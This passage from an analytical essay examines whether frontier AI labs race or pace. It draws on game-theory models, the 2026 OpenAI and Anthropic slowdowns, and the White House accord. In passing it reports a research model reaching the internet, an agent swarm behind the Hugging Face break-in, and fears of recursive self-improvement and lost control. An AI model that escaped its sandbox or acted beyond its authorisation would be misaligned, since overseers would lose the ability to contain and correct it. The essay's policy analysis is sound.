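It also costs more than slowing down together. When both firms slow to speed g, each loses (1 − g)α from its own slower progress but gets (1 − g)β back because its rival is slower too. A leader that slows down alone gets nothing back. Against a rival that always races, it gains from slowing down only if

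λ > (1 − g)α

If α is 10% and β is 6%, this condition requires a hazard above 5%, compared with 2% when both slow down. There are therefore three regions:

| Effective hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Both firms race, and neither would stick to permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold |
| 2% to 5% | Both racing and both pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other |
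| Above 5% | Pacing is stable, but racing from every position is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does |

"Stable" here means that neither firm could gain by changing its strategy, whatever position the two start from. The middle region resembles the stag hunt described earlier. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will race. It would wait if it expected the rival to slow down after catching up.

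Pacing is demanding for the leader, which has to let its rival draw level. When the frontier is slightly above the threshold, two level firms both pause until safety catches up. But if safety is far behind, the wait would be so long, and so dangerous in itself, that both firms race even under the pacing strategy. Labs that believe they passed the safe point long ago can take little comfort from this model.

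The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which real labs don't. If one lab thinks the threshold is six months further away than the other does, it will speed up in good faith and appear to be cheating. On the other hand, development is free in the model, whereas a real lab can save on computing by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' own profits, and note that firms that cared about losses to society would find it easier to pace.

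### What secrecy does to a promise

Two firms can enforce an agreed pace if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks it. The threat works best if firms notice a breach quickly. Labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

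With the numbers used so far and a constant hazard of 3%, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 2.1%, where pacing is barely worthwhile, a lag of more than about five months is enough to break it. These are figures for a slow-growing industry. If growth, discounting and hazard were all ten times as high, the limit of 4.8 years would shrink to just under six months, which is about how long OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before launching it. (A lab that lets an embedded evaluator report on its internal progress effectively shortens the lag.)

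In this version, hidden models cause no danger until the firm deploys them. That assumption is too generous, since the Hugging Face break-in came mostly from a model OpenAI never meant to release. But the effect of the lag on trust doesn't depend on it, because a lab can't respond to something it doesn't know about.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2013 paper. They found that teams often took more risks when they knew more about each other's skill. Teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot change their skill, so a team that discovers a rival close behind drops some precautions to stay in front. The firms in the newer model learn about each other's conduct and can react to it. They also share a market, so a leader that lets its rival catch up still has a business, while the losing team in the 2013 model cannot influence what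 it gets.

Openness is therefore more likely to help when labs compete repeatedly and can respond to each other's actions, but it may do harm in a single, final race. Labs that expect recursive self-improvement to settle the competition permanently may think they are in such a race, even if today's market looks like repeated competition.

### What one lab achieves alone

Gan, whose model attributes much of the labs' speed to the contest for a prize, also works out what happens if one of three racing labs commits to a lower speed. All three start with half their computing in capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The other two then choose whatever speed suits them best:

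| Share of computing the careful lab puts into research | Share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to use the careful lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, one lab nearly stops, and the industry gets 27% of the safety it would get from a rule that bound everyone. Most of that gain comes from removing nearly all of that lab's third of the hazard, which alone would lower the risk to about 61%. The rest comes from the rivals' slower pace.

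When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would be worth without winning it. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value. If the prize is below the threshold, the rivals speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

Gan also concludes that labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to move at the safer common speed, because each would gain by speeding up again. This is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion, largely because labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. Nobody can therefore punish a lab for breaking its pledge. Whether a pledge would hold in practice depends on how soon rivals would discover a breach and whether they would respond.

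### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face break-in, and again from 20 September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

No single public incident prompted Anthropic's slowdown. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei disclosed the delay in his essay of 30 November. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and now waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors.

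| Slowdown | Apparent trigger | Length | What slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in and signs of stronger hacking ability | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
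| Anthropic, pretraining | Security work, judging by its prospectus and press reports | At least six weeks | Pretraining of a frontier model |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each new model | Use of that model to build the next |

All four left the companies free to keep selling their existing models. OpenAI's September pause overlapped with its developer conference. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September the company presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-in.

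Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Until it lists, the company won't have to defend each pause to public shareholders. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also want a return.

Competitors responded to OpenAI's first pause with public statements, but none is publicly known to have stopped training because of it. In September Amodei called on every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. Anthropic seems to have had its own reasons for its delay, and rivals can hardly copy a pause they learn about only when it is nearly over. OpenAI's pauses therefore don't show that labs will follow each other, and they were too short to test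 whether a rival would take advantage.

The 14-day wait is the smallest of these measures but may come to matter more. If a lab produces a new generation of models every 13 weeks and needs each generation's help to begin the next, a two-week wait stretches the cycle to 15 weeks, and the lab gets through about 13% fewer generations a year. If AI speeds up research until a generation takes only four weeks, the same wait stretches the cycle to six, and the lab gets through a third fewer. The real effect would be weaker, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. Still, a fixed wait slows a lab most when its AI is improving fastest, which is when overseers most need the time.

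### What these slowdowns cost

Neither company has published a figure for lost sales, so outsiders can only estimate rough upper limits. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to over $40 billion. If the August pause had delayed all of that growth by two weeks, revenue would have been about 4% lower, or about $140 million a month, until the company caught up. The true figure is probably smaller, because much of the growth came from products already on sale. The pauses could also have contributed to the disappointing model that insiders blamed for the autumn's flat revenue, although nobody quoted in the reports says so.

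Anthropic spent about $1.6 billion a month on computing for research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, leaving every research chip idle for six weeks would waste about $2.2 billion. But the company delayed only one kind of work, and it was so short of computing that it could use some of the chips elsewhere. At the $400,000 that Karpf says Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, moving 100 people costs at least $40 million a year in wages, which is trivial for the company. Losing whatever those people would otherwise have built matters more, and the size of that loss depends on whether Anthropic hires others to build it instead.

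The recovery in Anthropic's share price by early December doesn't show that investors welcomed the slowdown or that it cost the company nothing. Even a delay that cost $1 billion would lower the value of a $1.75 trillion company by only about 0.06%, and the shares swung far more than that on other news in their first weeks of trading.

### An accord without a speed limit

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to do likewise.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

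- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In passages that Gan quotes, they describe themselves as "committed to doing this" and add that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

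The accord doesn't regulate how fast labs develop their models. In Gan's model, each lab therefore gains as much from speeding up as it did before, and the race doesn't slow. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work, but labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this.

That may underrate what an audit can do. If an auditor found a serious fault and the board paused training until staff repaired it, the lab would slow down. But the accord leaves that decision to the board, which also has to think about rivals. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a competitor couldn't tell whether a quiet month at another lab was a safety pause or a technical problem. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well audits work.

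### The case for slowing down together

Much of the case for coordination comes from people who work at the labs. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated July 2026, had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies by September. It appears to be the petition, mentioned earlier, whose signers said no lab could risk slowing down alone. According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the signers asked for US support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI. They were asking for the means to slow down, such as ways to check what other labs are doing. Someone who is unsure whether a slowdown is needed yet could also support that request.

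Anthropic had raised a similar idea in its June paper on AI that helps build its successors. The company warned that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control. Scientific American reported that it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on arms-control treaties for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Few other details were available.

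By September Amodei had become convinced that labs should slow down. In his first essay, he cited the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study alignment in models that are finally capable enough to learn from.

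Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is the one that would change the labs' incentives, because it would let each lab slow down without falling behind the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that agreement could move the industry from racing to pacing when the hazard is in the middle region, where both are stable.

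In his November essay, Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for a US law. Besides the testing and evaluator requirements described earlier, the outline includes pacing of the frontier and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following it. But he rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

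### What could go wrong with a joint slowdown

The most common objection to slowing down is that if American labs do it and Chinese ones don't, each extra month of preparation shortens the American lead by a month. An American lab that halves its speed takes 24 months to do 12 months' work, so a rival that keeps its old speed gains 12 months on it. The year or two that Amodei wants would therefore erase any lead shorter than that. Chinese labs might also slow down if they rely on copying American advances, but nobody can count on that.

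Amodei proposes negotiating with China while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of advanced chips. These aims conflict, since a Chinese official might see little reason to accept both a slower pace and a permanent shortage of chips. Still, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Rivals can also fear the same disaster without trusting or liking each other, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. However, a state that cares mainly about military power may value being ahead much more than a company does, which would make pacing harder.

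A slowdown also delays any benefits from AI. Amodei, who has argued for slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year once it was capable enough, and that a slowdown postponed this by a year. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a low threshold for anyone who takes the danger seriously. But if the year produced no better safety research, a million people would die who could have been saved, so the argument depends on how labs would use the time. A slowdown need not keep existing models from patients or scientists, and Gan notes that a limit on research would free computing power for customers.

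Other critics suspect the motives of the companies that ask for limits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. That depends on how the limit works. If every lab has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, only the leader slows down at first, and the follower can catch up. A law could do something similar by restricting only models above a certain capability. This would weaken the incumbents' market position, but it would also bring more companies close to a dangerous level of capability.

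Antitrust law is a practical obstacle to companies slowing down together. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if they mean well, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance allows for qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Labs could avoid the problem if a government set the limit, or if each lab slowed down because it saw the others doing so, without any agreement.

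A lab that agreed to slow down could also keep training a model in secret, and treaty inspectors can't count models as easily as missiles. They would have to examine computing use and internal research, which might expose trade secrets or help another government's spies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, pacing can survive some delay in detection, and the more dangerous racing is, the longer that delay can be.

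Some people doubt that the companies want to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against this view. But six weeks is far less than the year or two Amodei describes as useful, and the company had separate security reasons for the delay.

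### Which proposals limit speed

Many of these proposals sound alike, because almost all of them mention testing. They differ in whether a lab that passed every test could still go as fast as it liked:

| Measure or proposal | What it requires | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls and audits, voluntarily | No |
| Embedded evaluators alone | Outside access to the lab's work | No, though they could check a limit |
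| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Development of tools for pacing | Not yet |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A delay before new models help build others | Yes, but only at Anthropic and voluntarily |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Risk assessment, testing, evaluators, speed limits and pacing | Yes, if Congress passes the last two parts |
| Gan's common rule | The same cap on research computing for every lab | Yes |

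Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues for the strictest option, an outright ban on superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning. A ban would limit what labs may build, whereas pacing only affects how soon they build it. Someone who thinks safety research will never catch up has good reason to prefer a ban. But a ban faces the same difficulties with China and inspection as pacing does, and it gives up more of the benefits.

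Companies that want a national rule may have to deal with states in the meantime. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens from AI's dangers.

A limit on the speed of AI development has to be tied to something measurable. A waiting period is the easiest to check, because an evaluator only has to compare two dates. Checking a cap on research computing means finding out what each chip is doing, and a lab could relabel capability work as safety work. A lab could also obey the cap and still speed up by finding better algorithms. A direct limit on capability would cover those gains, but it would rely on the same tests that are becoming inadequate for the strongest models.
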